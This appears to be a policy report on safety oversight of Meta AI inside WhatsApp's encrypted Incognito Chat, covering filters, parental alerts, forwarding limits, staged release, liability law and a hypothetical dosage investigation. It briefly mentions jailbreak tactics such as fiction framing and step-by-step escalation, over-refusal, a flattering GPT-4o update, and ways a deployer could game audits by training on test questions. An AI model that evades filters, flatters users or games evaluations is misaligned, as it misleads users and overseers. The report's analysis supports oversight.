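It isn't clear which classifiers Meta uses in Incognito Chat. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire name Llama Guard 2, Code Shield and CyberSec Eval 2, but they cite a Meta page about Llama 3, a 2024 model. Incognito Chat launched two years later with a different model, Muse Spark. In addition, CyberSec Eval 2 is a set of tests for models, not a filter that runs during a chat.

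The October 2026 edition of Meta's white paper, which is a better guide to the present system, confirms that some models in the enclave classify their inputs. Its list of logged components includes "thresholds for integrity checks" and an "integrity database". The thresholds have their own section of the log, so Meta can make the filter stricter without replacing the model, and outsiders could in principle see that something had changed. Researchers may not be able to read the thresholds, because the thresholds don't clearly belong to any of the five types of component that Meta lists as open or private.

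Christakis and Swire expect refusals and classifiers to miss the same things in encrypted chats as elsewhere, including ambiguous requests, new tricks for getting round the rules, harmful requests presented as fiction, and conversations that build up to a harmful request in small steps.

Filters for weapons or hate speech don't catch wrong answers to innocent questions. They would let through "Yes, that should be fine" even if it approved a double dose of paracetamol. A deployer could add a checker that identifies the medicine, the amount and the time since the last dose, then compares them with a table copied from the local drug label. If the draft answer permitted a prohibited dose, the enclave would replace it. If the user hadn't mentioned the last dose, the assistant would ask about it. Pharmacists could check the table line by line, which they can't do with a model. But the checker would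 cover only the medicines in the table, and it would fail if the software mistook extra-strength tablets for ordinary ones.

Developers generally train models to respond to prompts about suicide and self-harm by directing people to help instead of simply refusing. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes how more than 75 clinicians reviewed Meta AI's responses to hundreds of such prompts. Meta is using their comments to make the assistant acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly. A referral still depends on the model recognising the danger. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, found in its tests that Meta AI regularly missed clear signs of self-harm and suicide risk.

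The last safeguard is to stop answering. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told journalists that Incognito Chat will steer users towards helpful information if it can, then refuse, and "eventually even just stop interacting with the user completely", according to Good Morning America. The enclave can count its refusals within a session because the phone sends the earlier conversation with each new message. It stores nothing between sessions, so starting a new chat resets the count unless the app keeps one on the phone.

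A block like this suits someone who keeps asking for bomb instructions. Someone who keeps writing about suicide needs a different rule, because a block could be dangerous for them and would conflict with Meta's aim of not shutting such conversations down.

### When a stricter filter does more harm

Every filter also blocks some good answers. Common Sense Media found that Meta AI engaged with hate speech and eating-disorder behaviour, yet refused to help with legitimate questions about friendships, growing up and emotional support. Moving a single threshold can't fix both problems, because a lower one would catch more harmful material but also block even more legitimate questions.

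This invented example shows how the harm from filtering can grow. Out of 100,000 dosage answers, 750 wrongly approve a prohibited dose. A moderate filter catches 80% of these and blocks 2% of the other answers. A strict filter catches 95% but blocks 10% of the others. One in ten people who receive a wrong approval takes the dose because of it. One in 100 people whose answer the filter blocks guesses and takes too much.

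| | No filter | Moderate filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals that reach users | 750 | 150 | 38 |
| Other answers blocked | 0 | 1,985 | 9,925 |
| People who take a prohibited dose as a result | 75 | 41 | 110 |

The strict filter lets through the fewest dangerous answers but leads to the most overdoses. If nobody guessed after a refusal, it would lead to about four overdoses, the fewest of the three. A deployer that measures only how many dangerous answers get through (the first row) would choose the strict filter whether or not people guess.

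When an answer is blocked, what the user sees instead therefore matters a great deal. A parent with a feverish child who sees only "I can't help with that" is left to guess. Showing the relevant lines of the drug label and a pharmacist's number would answer many of the blocked questions and probably reduce the guessing.

### Parental alerts and settings for teenagers

In July 2026, Meta began telling parents when a teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI. A dedicated AI system looks for clear references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and a person reviews every flagged chat before Meta sends an alert. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The parent receives advice on how to raise the subject but not the teenager's message, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*.

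The alerts started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. Vikhyat's *Meta AI can now alert parents when teens discuss self-harm* says they cover chats on Instagram, Facebook and Meta Horizon. It doesn't list WhatsApp, so the alerts appear to miss even the ordinary WhatsApp chats with Meta AI that Meta can read.

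The present system couldn't work in a sealed chat, because the reviewer has no text to read and the enclave has no record of whose parent to contact. A classifier in the enclave could send its result to the teenager's phone, and the phone could notify the parent, but nobody would check for false alarms. If one chat in 1,000 showed a real risk, and the classifier had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, parents would receive about 11 false alerts for every true one.

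Meta is also building a way to contact the emergency services when a conversation with an adult or a teenager suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals in the past year. For this too, Meta needs the text and some idea of who wrote it. In a chat Meta can't read, the closest substitute is a button that calls a local crisis line from the user's own phone, which reveals nothing to Meta but works only if the user presses it.

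Settings that change what the assistant will discuss are easier to combine with encryption. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp officially launches parental controls for teens* (2026) reported on 30 September that parents can choose between a default 13+ setting for Meta AI and a stricter one, and lock the choice with a PIN. They can also see when their child joins or leaves a group, but can't read the child's messages. For younger children, WhatsApp has parent-managed accounts without Meta AI, according to Help Net Security's *WhatsApp is giving parents peace of mind over their kids’ privacy*.

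WABetaInfo doesn't mention whether the stricter setting applies in Incognito Chat. The age check Good Morning America described at launch was meant to keep out children under 13, so older teenagers may be able to use the mode. A tester with a supervised account could check whether the setting applies by asking the same questions in Incognito Chat and in a regular chat.

| Measure | Where Meta offers it | Could it work in a sealed chat? |
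|---|---|---|
| Alert to parents about self-harm | Meta AI on Instagram, Facebook and Horizon, for supervised teenagers | Not with human review |
| Topics a teenager asked about | Instagram and Messenger | Only if the phone compiled the list |
| Call to the emergency services | In development | No, unless the user starts the call |
| 13+ or stricter setting for Meta AI | Instagram and WhatsApp | Yes, if the phone sends the setting with each question |

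The topic list shows parents up to ten subjects from the past seven days but no messages, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. A topic appears even if the assistant declined to answer, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). A teenager who knows this may move a sensitive question to a sealed chat, which keeps no list. This is a reason to make answers there at least as safe as those elsewhere.

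All these tools depend on a parent who has signed up and whom the teenager can safely trust. In February, Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, criticized similar alerts for Instagram searches. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta was "shifting the burden to parents" instead of fixing its products, and that children deserve protection whether or not their parents use supervision tools. His argument is stronger for an assistant, because Meta can change how the assistant answers every teenager.

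### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp used to let people forward a message to as many as 256 chats at once. In 2018, after false rumours about child kidnappers led to lynchings in India, it cut the limit to 20, and to five for users in India. It extended the limit of five to the rest of the world in January 2019. Since April 2020, it has let people forward messages labelled "forwarded many times" to only one chat at a time.

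WhatsApp reports that the limit of five reduced forwarding worldwide by 25% and that the 2020 rule cut the number of highly forwarded messages by 70%. These are large reductions, but the figures include both true and false messages because WhatsApp can't read them. A text copied into a new message also no longer counts as forwarded, so some of the 70% drop may be messages that people kept sharing as copies. In Uttar Pradesh, false messages were still spreading through long chains of groups in 2023.

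In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) tested the earlier limits with a model from epidemiology. Each user is "susceptible" before seeing the message, "exposed" after receiving it in a group, and "infected" after sharing it.

The simulation starts with one infected user chosen at random, who sends the message to some of their groups. Everyone in those groups becomes exposed. In each later round, some of the exposed users become infected and send the message to their own groups. Three numbers control the process:

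- Virality (α) is the probability that an exposed user shares the message.
- Exposition (β) is the rate at which exposed users become infected. It is hard to separate from virality, since the paper describes both as the chance that an exposed user goes on to share.
- The forward limit (φ) is the largest number of groups to which one user can send the message. The researchers compared 5, 20 and 256.

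To make the network realistic, the researchers joined public political groups in three countries and recorded each group's members. Most groups were closely connected, and any two in the main network were about three steps apart on average. The researchers also measured how quickly real images moved between groups, and used those delays to convert the simulation's rounds into minutes. The last row of the table gives results with a limit of five.

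| | Brazil | India | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 414 | 5,839 | 217 |
| Users | 17,465 | 362,739 | 8,388 |
| Data collected | August to November 2018 | March to June 2019 | March to June 2019 |
| Simulated spread | About half of users had shared it after two days | 60% of users had seen it after 200 minutes | More than two weeks for 80% of users to share it |

The speed in India partly reflects automated accounts, which the researchers found more often there.

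Lower limits slowed the message but didn't stop it when it was highly viral. The size of the delay is less certain. It is about tenfold at any level of virality in the results section, but "up to two orders of magnitude", or a hundredfold, in the conclusion, which compares a limit of five with the original 256. The tenfold figure is safer to quote.

The finding that limits don't stop a viral message follows partly from the basic model's assumptions. Infected users never recover or lose interest, and exposed users get a new chance to share in every round, so almost everyone in a connected network eventually shares the message. A second version, in which the message dies out after a fixed time, is a fairer test. With a forwarding limit of five and moderate virality, a message that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds infected nearly all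 of them. At around 50 rounds, many users had seen the message but few had shared it. Melo and colleagues identify this as the time to switch off forwarding for that message.

The model also assumes that a person will never send the message to more groups than the limit allows. On WhatsApp, the limit applies each time someone forwards a message, so a campaigner can send it to five chats and then to five more. Real limits probably slow down casual sharers more than organised ones.

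### Fewer rumours, but the same beliefs

Slowing a rumour is useful only if it changes what people believe or do. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 700 WhatsApp users in the weeks before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group to turn off automatic downloads of images, videos and audio for three weeks, and not to open any such files manually. They paid participants and monitored compliance.

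A few days after the election, everyone saw eight headlines, four true and four false, and said whether they had seen each one before and whether they believed it. The people without automatic downloads recalled 0.38 standard deviations fewer false rumours. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in this group would have recalled fewer false rumours than about 65% of the comparison group. Recall of true news also fell, but by less.

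On average, the two groups were equally good at telling true headlines from false ones, and political polarisation didn't change. But people who had been receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, while those who had rarely received any became worse. WhatsApp may have been a useful source of news as well as rumours for the people who became worse.

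A larger experiment before elections in 2024 produced much the same pattern. *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025) reports results from 2,220 people in India, South Africa and Brazil. The researchers asked participants to turn off media downloads or keep to a strict daily time limit for four weeks. Participants saw less misinformation and less news, and felt happier and less anxious, but they didn't get better at judging headlines. The larger sample matters because Ventura and Tucker say the first Brazilian study had limited statistical power.

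These results should make a deployer cautious about treating exposure as harm, but not lead it to assume that a wrong answer from an assistant is equally harmless. Voters often have firm opinions about the candidates before they hear a rumour, whereas someone who asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her tablets doesn't know, and may act on the answer within minutes.

### Matching known falsehoods on the phone

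WhatsApp could also warn people about particular rumours without reading their messages. Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, propose sending fact-checkers' findings to users' phones, so that messages don't have to be sent to the fact-checkers.

WhatsApp would keep a list of images already proved false, stored as short codes like those tiplines use to group similar pictures. The app would download the list and update it regularly. When a user chose an image to send, the phone would compute the image's code and look for a match before encrypting it. If it found one, it could show a warning or refuse to send the image. The recipient's phone would make the same check after decryption and could show a link to the fact-check.

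To estimate how much this might help, the researchers looked for fact-checked images in public political groups from Brazil's 2018 election and India's 2019 election. In Brazil, they found 135 false images that had been shared 2,209 times, and 40.7% of those shares came after a fact-checker had debunked the image. In India, they found 205 images that had been shared 2,944 times, and 82.2% of the shares came after the debunking. One Indian image accounted for more than 1,000 of those later shares, and without it the Indian figure falls to 71.7%.

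Like the earlier estimates for tiplines, these percentages are upper limits on what a warning could prevent. They also cover only images popular enough to attract a fact-checker.

Reis and colleagues argue that the design respects end-to-end encryption because the matching happens on the phone and WhatsApp learns nothing from it. They acknowledge that adding software to the app creates new opportunities for security breaches. A more serious problem is that users can't tell from a code which picture it stands for. A government could press WhatsApp to add a protest poster to the list, and the phone would block that too. Publishing each code beside its fact-check would help, since outsiders could compute the code from the picture and check that the two match.

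The proposal would also let Facebook keep statistics on how often matches occur and on users who repeatedly send false content. Counts with added noise might be defensible, but a record of who sent what would undo the privacy that the rest of the design protects.

A list of codes would catch almost none of an assistant's errors, because the wording changes from one answer to the next. But a language model inside the enclave could compare the meaning of a draft answer with a list of known false claims before the user reads the answer. This would not require checking anyone else's messages.

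### Errors that spread without forwarding

If a faulty model gives 10,000 people the same wrong advice, a limit on forwarding protects none of them.

Forwarding could still add to the damage. If 1% of those 10,000 people pasted the answer into a group chat where 50 members read it, the advice would reach another 5,000 people. Stopping all of those messages would prevent a third of the total exposure, while correcting the model would prevent all of it. The 1% is invented, but researchers could estimate the actual rate from donated group chats.

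Existing limits work poorly even for that third. An answer pasted from an assistant is a new message, so it carries no forwarding label until people have forwarded it. It would be better if the app attached a note saying that Meta AI wrote the text in answer to one person's question. A reader might then notice that a dose suitable for an adult isn't suitable for her child. The note would be lost if someone retyped the answer or sent a screenshot.

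A deployer could correct harmful answers with something like a product recall. If testers found that an assistant had given wrong paracetamol advice in Hindi for three days, the app could show a correction to everyone using it in Hindi, without the deployer needing to know who had asked. Most people would receive a notice that didn't concern them, so this would suit only serious errors. But it is one of the few ways to reach someone whose encrypted chat is already gone.

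### Staged release and rollback

A faulty update harms fewer people if the deployer catches it before everyone has it. In a staged release, the deployer gives a new version to a small random share of users, compares its results with the old version's, and expands the release only if nothing has gone wrong.

Private Processing already has much of what it would need to release a new version gradually and compare it with the old one. To update the software, Meta starts new enclaves with the new version, directs new traffic to them, and then shuts down the old ones. It could at first send only a tenth of conversations to the new version. For a fair comparison, each phone would have to choose its version at random and keep it for the whole week, much as phones assign themselves to test groups in the counting system for Scam Alert.

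A small first stage limits the damage but also makes it hard to detect. The weekly dosage count described earlier covers 2 million users in one country, who ask 40,000 dosage questions and receive 300 dangerous answers. The table shows how many flags the classifier would produce among people with the new version. The last column combines chance variation with the privacy noise, which has a standard deviation of about 14 people however small the group is.

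| Share of users with the new version | Flags if nothing changes | Flags if dangerous answers rise by half | Flags if they rise tenfold | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 8 | 31 | 14 |
| 10% | 67 | 80 | 307 | 16 |
| 50% | 333 | 400 | 1,535 | 23 |

If 10% of users get the new version first, a tenfold rise in harmful answers would be obvious within a week, and it would have reached 300 people instead of 3,000. A 50% rise would be hard to detect at that stage and would only begin to show once half the users had the new version. If only 1% of users had it, even a tenfold rise would be hard to distinguish from chance. Staged release therefore guards against serious faults, but to catch smaller ones, testers need to put their fixed questions to the new version before any user gets it.

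When something goes wrong with a version, the deployer has to withdraw it. The deployer can send traffic back to the previous version if that version's entry in the public log has not expired. Entries for models last on the order of months, so the previous model's entry would usually still be valid. If the fault is in the system prompt, the deployer can replace only the prompt, because the prompt and the model have separate entries.

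Meta also keeps a list of versions that phones should reject, intended for accidental releases. It publishes the list every three hours, and each signature on it lasts 24 hours. A server holding an older list could therefore pass the phone's check for up to a day after Meta revoked a version. If an update doubled the dangerous answers in the example from 300 to 600 a week, that extra day of use would affect about 43 more people. Discovering the fault would probably take far longer than withdrawing the update. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had become too flattering, but that fault was obvious enough for users to post examples in public.

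A topic restriction can protect people while engineers look for the cause of harmful answers. For example, the assistant might show the official label for children's paracetamol instead of giving its own advice. The restriction should be as narrow as the evidence allows. If tests show failures only in Hausa, there is little reason to refuse the same question in English. The restriction also needs an end date, because a company has little incentive to lift one that protects it from complaints.

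Deployers should publish these restrictions. WhatsApp's hidden instruction not to recommend a regulator shows that a company can also use them to protect itself, and a user who gets a vague refusal can't tell whether it is meant to prevent harm or to protect the company.

### Checking that a change worked

A deployer should define success before making a change. For the dosage filter, success might mean cutting wrong approvals by at least half while refusing no more than 2% of permitted doses. Without the second condition, an assistant that refused every question would pass.

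The test should use new questions, since engineers may have tuned the assistant to the old ones. It should include questions about prohibited and permitted doses, questions that lack a key fact, and questions about related subjects, because an instruction to be careful with paracetamol could make the assistant refuse harmless questions about vitamins or tell people with headaches to go to hospital. Clinicians or pharmacists should grade a sample of the refusals too. A refusal that tells someone to call a poison centre after an overdose is a good answer, but a classifier that only counts refusals would record it as a failure.

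The next step is to release the change to a random half of users, which separates its effect in real use from those of a flu season or a news story about painkillers. The deployer can get counts for each half from sealed chats, but only if the counting classifier stays the same. If that classifier also blocks answers, the count will fall to zero even though the classifier still misses the same dangerous answers. An independent classifier, or people reading donated chats, has to measure what gets through.

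None of this shows what people do after a refusal, which determined whether the strict filter in the example was better or worse than no filter. Researchers could recruit volunteers, describe a realistic situation to them, such as having a headache four hours after their last tablets, and randomly assign them to an assistant with or without the filter. They would then ask each person what they would take and when. If 10% chose a prohibited dose without the filter and 5% did with it, a study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People in pain at two in the morning may make worse decisions than they would in a study, so some of the volunteers should also keep diaries of the questions they ask at home.

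## What regulators can require and check

A deployer that tests its filters and counts its dangerous answers also creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire explain that recent cases against chatbot makers depend on what the company knew or should have known. These cases include lawsuits over the suicides of minors, and claims filed against OpenAI in April 2026 over deaths and injuries in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. The more carefully a company monitors chats for danger, the easier it becomes to show that it knew of a threat and failed to act.

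A sealed chat removes most of this evidence. Nobody can later show that Meta's staff saw a warning and ignored it. Christakis and Swire call this "no knowledge, no liability", but they don't think it protects the company completely, because a claimant can still argue that the company should have known. They conclude that responsibility has to move to the design stage, when the company decides what the model refuses and what the classifiers block.

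### Should the company have known?

Making companies responsible for an assistant's design works better for some harms than for others. If a user tells an assistant about a planned attack, the sign of danger is in that person's message, and no test before release could have revealed it. A wrong answer about ibuprofen is a fault in the product, and the company can look for it by asking its own model the same question.

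That matters in a negligence claim, where the claimant has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Every model that Kousar and colleagues tested wrongly approved some prohibited doses, so a deployer could hardly argue that nobody foresaw such mistakes. The claimant would still have to show that the company owed her a duty of care when giving free, general advice, and that the advice caused her injury. British lawyers are still working out how existing law applies to AI. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* describes a draft legal statement that covers false information from chatbots under the law on negligent misstatement.

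If courts don't expect a reasonable company to test whether its assistant gives wrong doses, a company that never tests faces less legal risk than one that tests and finds a problem. Even a private weekly count of dangerous answers would give the deployer knowledge that encrypted chats let it avoid. Regulators therefore have a good reason to make testing and counting compulsory, so that no company gains by staying ignorant.

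### Liability without fault

Under product liability law, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company knew anything or was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, even if the user paid nothing. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the company presents it and how people will foreseeably use it. Meta gives health issues as an example of what to ask in Incognito Chat, so it would struggle to argue that asking about a dosage is misuse.

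A company can defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so Meta's inability to read a particular chat would not help it if 300 questions from ordinary accounts would have exposed the defect.

Evidence is a bigger obstacle. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and presumes a defect if the company refuses. That rule would cover internal test results, but not a transcript that the company never had. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it. The directive specifically mentions difficulty due to technical or scientific complexity, and lawyers will probably argue about whether difficulty due to a missing chat also qualifies.

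An older ruling could help claimants. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes the 2015 Boston Scientific case, in which the EU's highest court held that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that it was faulty itself. By the same reasoning, a high failure rate in tests might show that an assistant was defective. The claimant would still have to show that the assistant gave her the bad advice.

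A 2021 ruling from the same court favours deployers. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A deployer could argue that an assistant's answer is likewise only information. The claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer. This seems the better argument, because the software will keep making the mistake until someone corrects it. No court appears to have settled the point for a chatbot.

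Incognito Chat reached the market in May 2026, before the directive applied, so parties may also dispute whether a later version counts as a new product. The directive does not bind Britain, but the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, proposes similar changes. They include treating AI systems as products and presuming a defect in cases with exceptional problems of evidence. The commission expects to make final recommendations in late 2027.

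### Which duties apply in December 2026

Liability rules usually apply after someone is hurt. Regulators can intervene earlier, but their powers over a private conversation with an assistant have large gaps.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), guidance from the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains that a chatbot is covered if it is part of such a service. It is not covered if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't produce pornography. Meta AI is part of WhatsApp and can search the web, so it appears to be covered. Standalone chatbots may not be covered. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, Ofcom declined to investigate xAI's separate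 Grok app in February 2026 but continued to investigate the social network X.

Covering AI assistants under the Act would do little to prevent harm from wrong medicine doses. The Act's duties concern illegal content and material harmful to children, so they would not apply to a mistake about an adult's paracetamol dose. Material harmful to children includes content that encourages someone to take a harmful quantity of a substance, but Ofcom's guidance is clear only about AI-generated content that users share. That would include an answer pasted into a group chat, but perhaps not one that only a single child reads.

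In February 2026, the UK government promised to bring all chatbot providers under the illegal-content duties. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets ministers do this by regulation, and they must report on progress by 31 December unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament. Companies that break the rules could be fined up to 10% of global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*. But the power covers only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI for a fixed list of serious crimes, such as terrorism. It could apply to an assistant that helps someone plan an attack, but not to one that miscalculates a dose. The House of Lords voted in March to make supplying certain unsafe chatbots a crime, but the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe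 AI chatbots* (2026).

The same Act will require coroners in England and Wales to tell Ofcom about most of the deaths they investigate of children aged 5 to 17, so that Ofcom can order companies to keep information about the child's internet use. Most of the section of the Act that sets this out is not yet in force. For a sealed chat, the order could preserve a report that the child had sent to the company, but not the conversation.

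The European Union's AI Act is more useful. Since August 2025, it has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The European Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, so an inspector can question the model behind an assistant in encrypted chats without seeing anyone's messages. However, systemic risks are large-scale harms linked to the most advanced capabilities, and a company could argue that dosage errors are too ordinary to qualify. The Act has separate incident-reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as some medical devices, but these do not normally cover a general-purpose assistant.

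The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms assess risks to public health and give data to approved researchers. In January 2026, the Commission applied these rules to WhatsApp, but only to Channels, its feature for public broadcasts. A private chat with Meta AI therefore seems to fall outside them. Even if the rules did cover such chats, the Act would let Meta contest a request for data it cannot access.

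California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Incognito Chat forgets everything when a session ends, so Meta could argue that the law doesn't apply to it. Covered companies must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and, from July 2027, report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

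| Law | What a deployer can do without readable chats | What it can't do, or can do only with help |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Assess risks, test filters, check ages | Find and report individual illegal exchanges |
| EU AI Act | Test and document the model, let the Commission evaluate it | Report an incident, unless a user, doctor or journalist reveals it |
| EU Digital Services Act | Assess risks to public health | Give researchers transcripts |
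| California's SB 243 | Write and publish a suicide protocol | Count crisis referrals, unless it collects private statistics |

Most of these duties are compatible with sealed chats because they concern the product or the company's procedures. For example, SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* describes an investigation into whether the company Novi checks ages properly, which Ofcom can judge without reading anyone's conversation.

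### What an inspector could ask for

No regulator described above clearly has the power to demand everything in the next table for a sealed chat. A law written for assistants in sealed chats could require all of it without opening the chats, but a deployer could formally meet each demand and still reveal very little.

| Demand | How a deployer could fake it or empty it of meaning | What the inspector can do about it |
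|---|---|---|
| Results on a fixed question set | Train the model on the questions, or test a better model than users get | Keep some questions secret and ask them through ordinary accounts |
| Classifier thresholds and error rates by language | Test on easy examples, or average all languages together | Supply the examples and require a minimum number for each language |
| Private statistics, with their noise settings | Define the harm narrowly, add too much noise, or change the classifier between counts | Fix the definition and settings in advance, and run both classifiers side by side after a change |
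| Records of how staff handle user reports | Hide the report button, or close complaints without investigating | Submit reports of genuine bad answers and follow what happens |
| A log of versions | Keep several versions valid at once, or leave some components out | Compare the log with internal release records and with fingerprints saved during tests |
| An outside audit | Choose a narrow scope, or have an old version audited | Set the scope, and require a new audit after major changes |

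An inspector can detect cheating quite easily by using secret questions. Suppose the inspector gives the deployer 300 dosage questions and keeps 300 similar ones secret. If the assistant fails three of the shared questions and 30 of the secret ones, chance can't plausibly explain the gap. The inspector needs new secret questions for each round.

An average across languages can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of 9,000 harmful answers in English but only half of 100 in Hausa. The combined figure is still 94.5%. A separate figure for Hausa is useful only if it is based on enough examples. If the deployer had tested only ten harmful Hausa answers and the classifier had caught five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

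A deployer could also meet every privacy rule by publishing a weekly count that is too noisy to be useful. With an epsilon of 0.001, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1,400 people, about twice the 667 flagged users in the earlier dosage example. A regulator should therefore set a maximum margin of error as well as a minimum level of privacy. For small groups, that may mean publishing less often.

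The version log is much more useful if a regulator can see the logged files. Meta withholds its prompts and models from researchers, but a regulator could demand them in confidence. If Meta explained how it computes the fingerprints, the regulator could compute each file's fingerprint and compare it with the public log. A match would show that the file is a version that phones accept, and the same check could confirm the classifier thresholds. A match would not show how many users received that version, so the regulator would also need records of how Meta divided the traffic.

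Even an honest audit can miss problems outside its scope. Trail of Bits and NCC Group examined privacy and security, so a regulator that wants to know about medical advice has to commission a separate audit of it.

### The dispute over compelled access

Some police forces and child-safety groups want more than inspections. A government could forbid sealed chats, so that the company always has a way to read users' conversations. It could also require scanning, in which a classifier inside the enclave looks for certain material and sends what it finds to the company or the police. At present, the classifiers' results stay inside the enclave.

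The British minister Lisa Nandy told Parliament in September that around 9,000 child sexual abuse offences a year involve an online element (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). She promised a law requiring protections on devices to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images. This plan would barely affect Incognito Chat, because Incognito Chat handled only text at launch and blocking an image on the phone doesn't require the messenger to read it. In November, Ofcom announced tougher rules for sites and apps in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

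Christakis and Swire expect police to argue for access to chats by citing Tumbler Ridge and an April 2026 case in Strasbourg, because chatbot conversations became evidence in both investigations. A company that can read its users' chats can also alert police to a threat, although OpenAI drew criticism for failing to do so before Tumbler Ridge. If encryption prevents the company from reading them, it can't give that warning. The assistant can still refuse to help plan an attack, but the user remains free to plan it elsewhere.

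Opponents reply that a way in built for one government could also be used by others, and by criminals who discover it. The harm would also fall on the great majority of users, whose chats are of no interest to the police. Christakis and Swire add that investigators have never had so much other material, including location records, device data and cloud backups. Investigators can still use this material when they can't read a chat. That is a good answer to the claim that encryption leaves police without information, but it doesn't help when the only warning of an attack was in the chat.

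Scanning for rare threats would also produce many false alarms. Suppose people hold 10 million sealed chats a week and 100 of them contain a real threat. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99.9% would flag 90 of those and about 10,000 harmless chats. Someone would have to read all the flagged chats, including novelists' drafts and angry remarks about an employer, or the police would receive about 111 false reports for every true one.

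These arguments are familiar from disputes about messages between people. With an assistant, the government would be asking the company to keep the ability to read conversations with its own product, which writes half of the text, rather than messages it carries for others. Companies normally have to answer for what their products do, and it seems odd that encryption should change that.

The company's authorship of the assistant's answers justifies controlling those answers more than it justifies access to the user's questions. The Crime and Policing Act makes a similar distinction. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom order services to use approved technology against child abuse material, even in private messages, and the Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend such orders to AI services for terrorist or child abuse material that the AI itself generates. A deployer could comply to a large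 extent by blocking the material inside the enclave, and an inspector could test the block from outside, without anyone seeing the user's questions. Whether the user wrote to a friend or to an assistant makes little difference to the case for letting police read what she wrote.

Compelled access is hard to justify for dangerous medical advice because a regulator has less intrusive ways to find the fault. Those methods are much weaker for threats of violence, and a government that values early warnings highly could reasonably conclude that compelled access is justified there. It would have to accept that some people would stop confiding in the assistant or move to another service.

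### A case of dangerous dosage advice

Suppose a poison centre tells a regulator that three callers in one week reported the same mistake by Incognito Chat. Each had already taken 4,000 mg of paracetamol that day, the maximum on the local label, and asked in Hindi about taking another 1,000 mg. They remember being told that it was safe, but none of them saved the chat.

The regulator needs the power to demand documents and order changes. Ofcom, for example, can't resolve individual complaints, but it can use them to judge whether a service protects its users (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026).

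On the first day, the regulator interviews the callers and records what they remember of the time, phone, app version and wording. It also orders the deployer to keep every model, prompt and threshold it used that week, along with any user reports. The order has to go out this early because the deployer may replace the faulty version before anyone can examine it. From these records, the regulator can establish which versions might have answered the callers, but not what the assistant told them.

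On the second day, testers ask Incognito Chat 300 questions in Hindi about prohibited doses. At two minutes per question, this takes five people two hours. The assistant approves 24 of the doses, or 8%, with a 95% range of about 5% to 12%. In ordinary Meta AI chats, it approves 7 of the same 300. Both tests use new accounts, so stored history doesn't explain the difference. The results show that Incognito Chat has a fault and that the callers' reports are believable. If the assistant had approved none of the doses, the testers should have tried the callers' own wording before closing the case.

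At this point, the regulator can order the deployer to show the official label in reply to Hindi questions about paracetamol until it has fixed the fault. The regulator doesn't need to know the cause or prove an injury, because the restriction barely inconveniences users and another week of wrong answers could cause liver failure.

During the next week, the regulator looks for the cause. The deployer hands over its prompts, models and release records, and inspectors check the fingerprints of these files against the public log. The records show that the deployer changed both the model and the system prompt ten days before the first call. Inspectors then test all four combinations of old and new model and prompt on the same questions, outside the enclave. If the old model with the new prompt fails 2% of the time, and the new model with the old prompt fails 8%, the new model is the likely cause.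 If internal test results show that the deployer saw the failures before release, the claimants would also have evidence of its knowledge, which the sealed chats could not provide.

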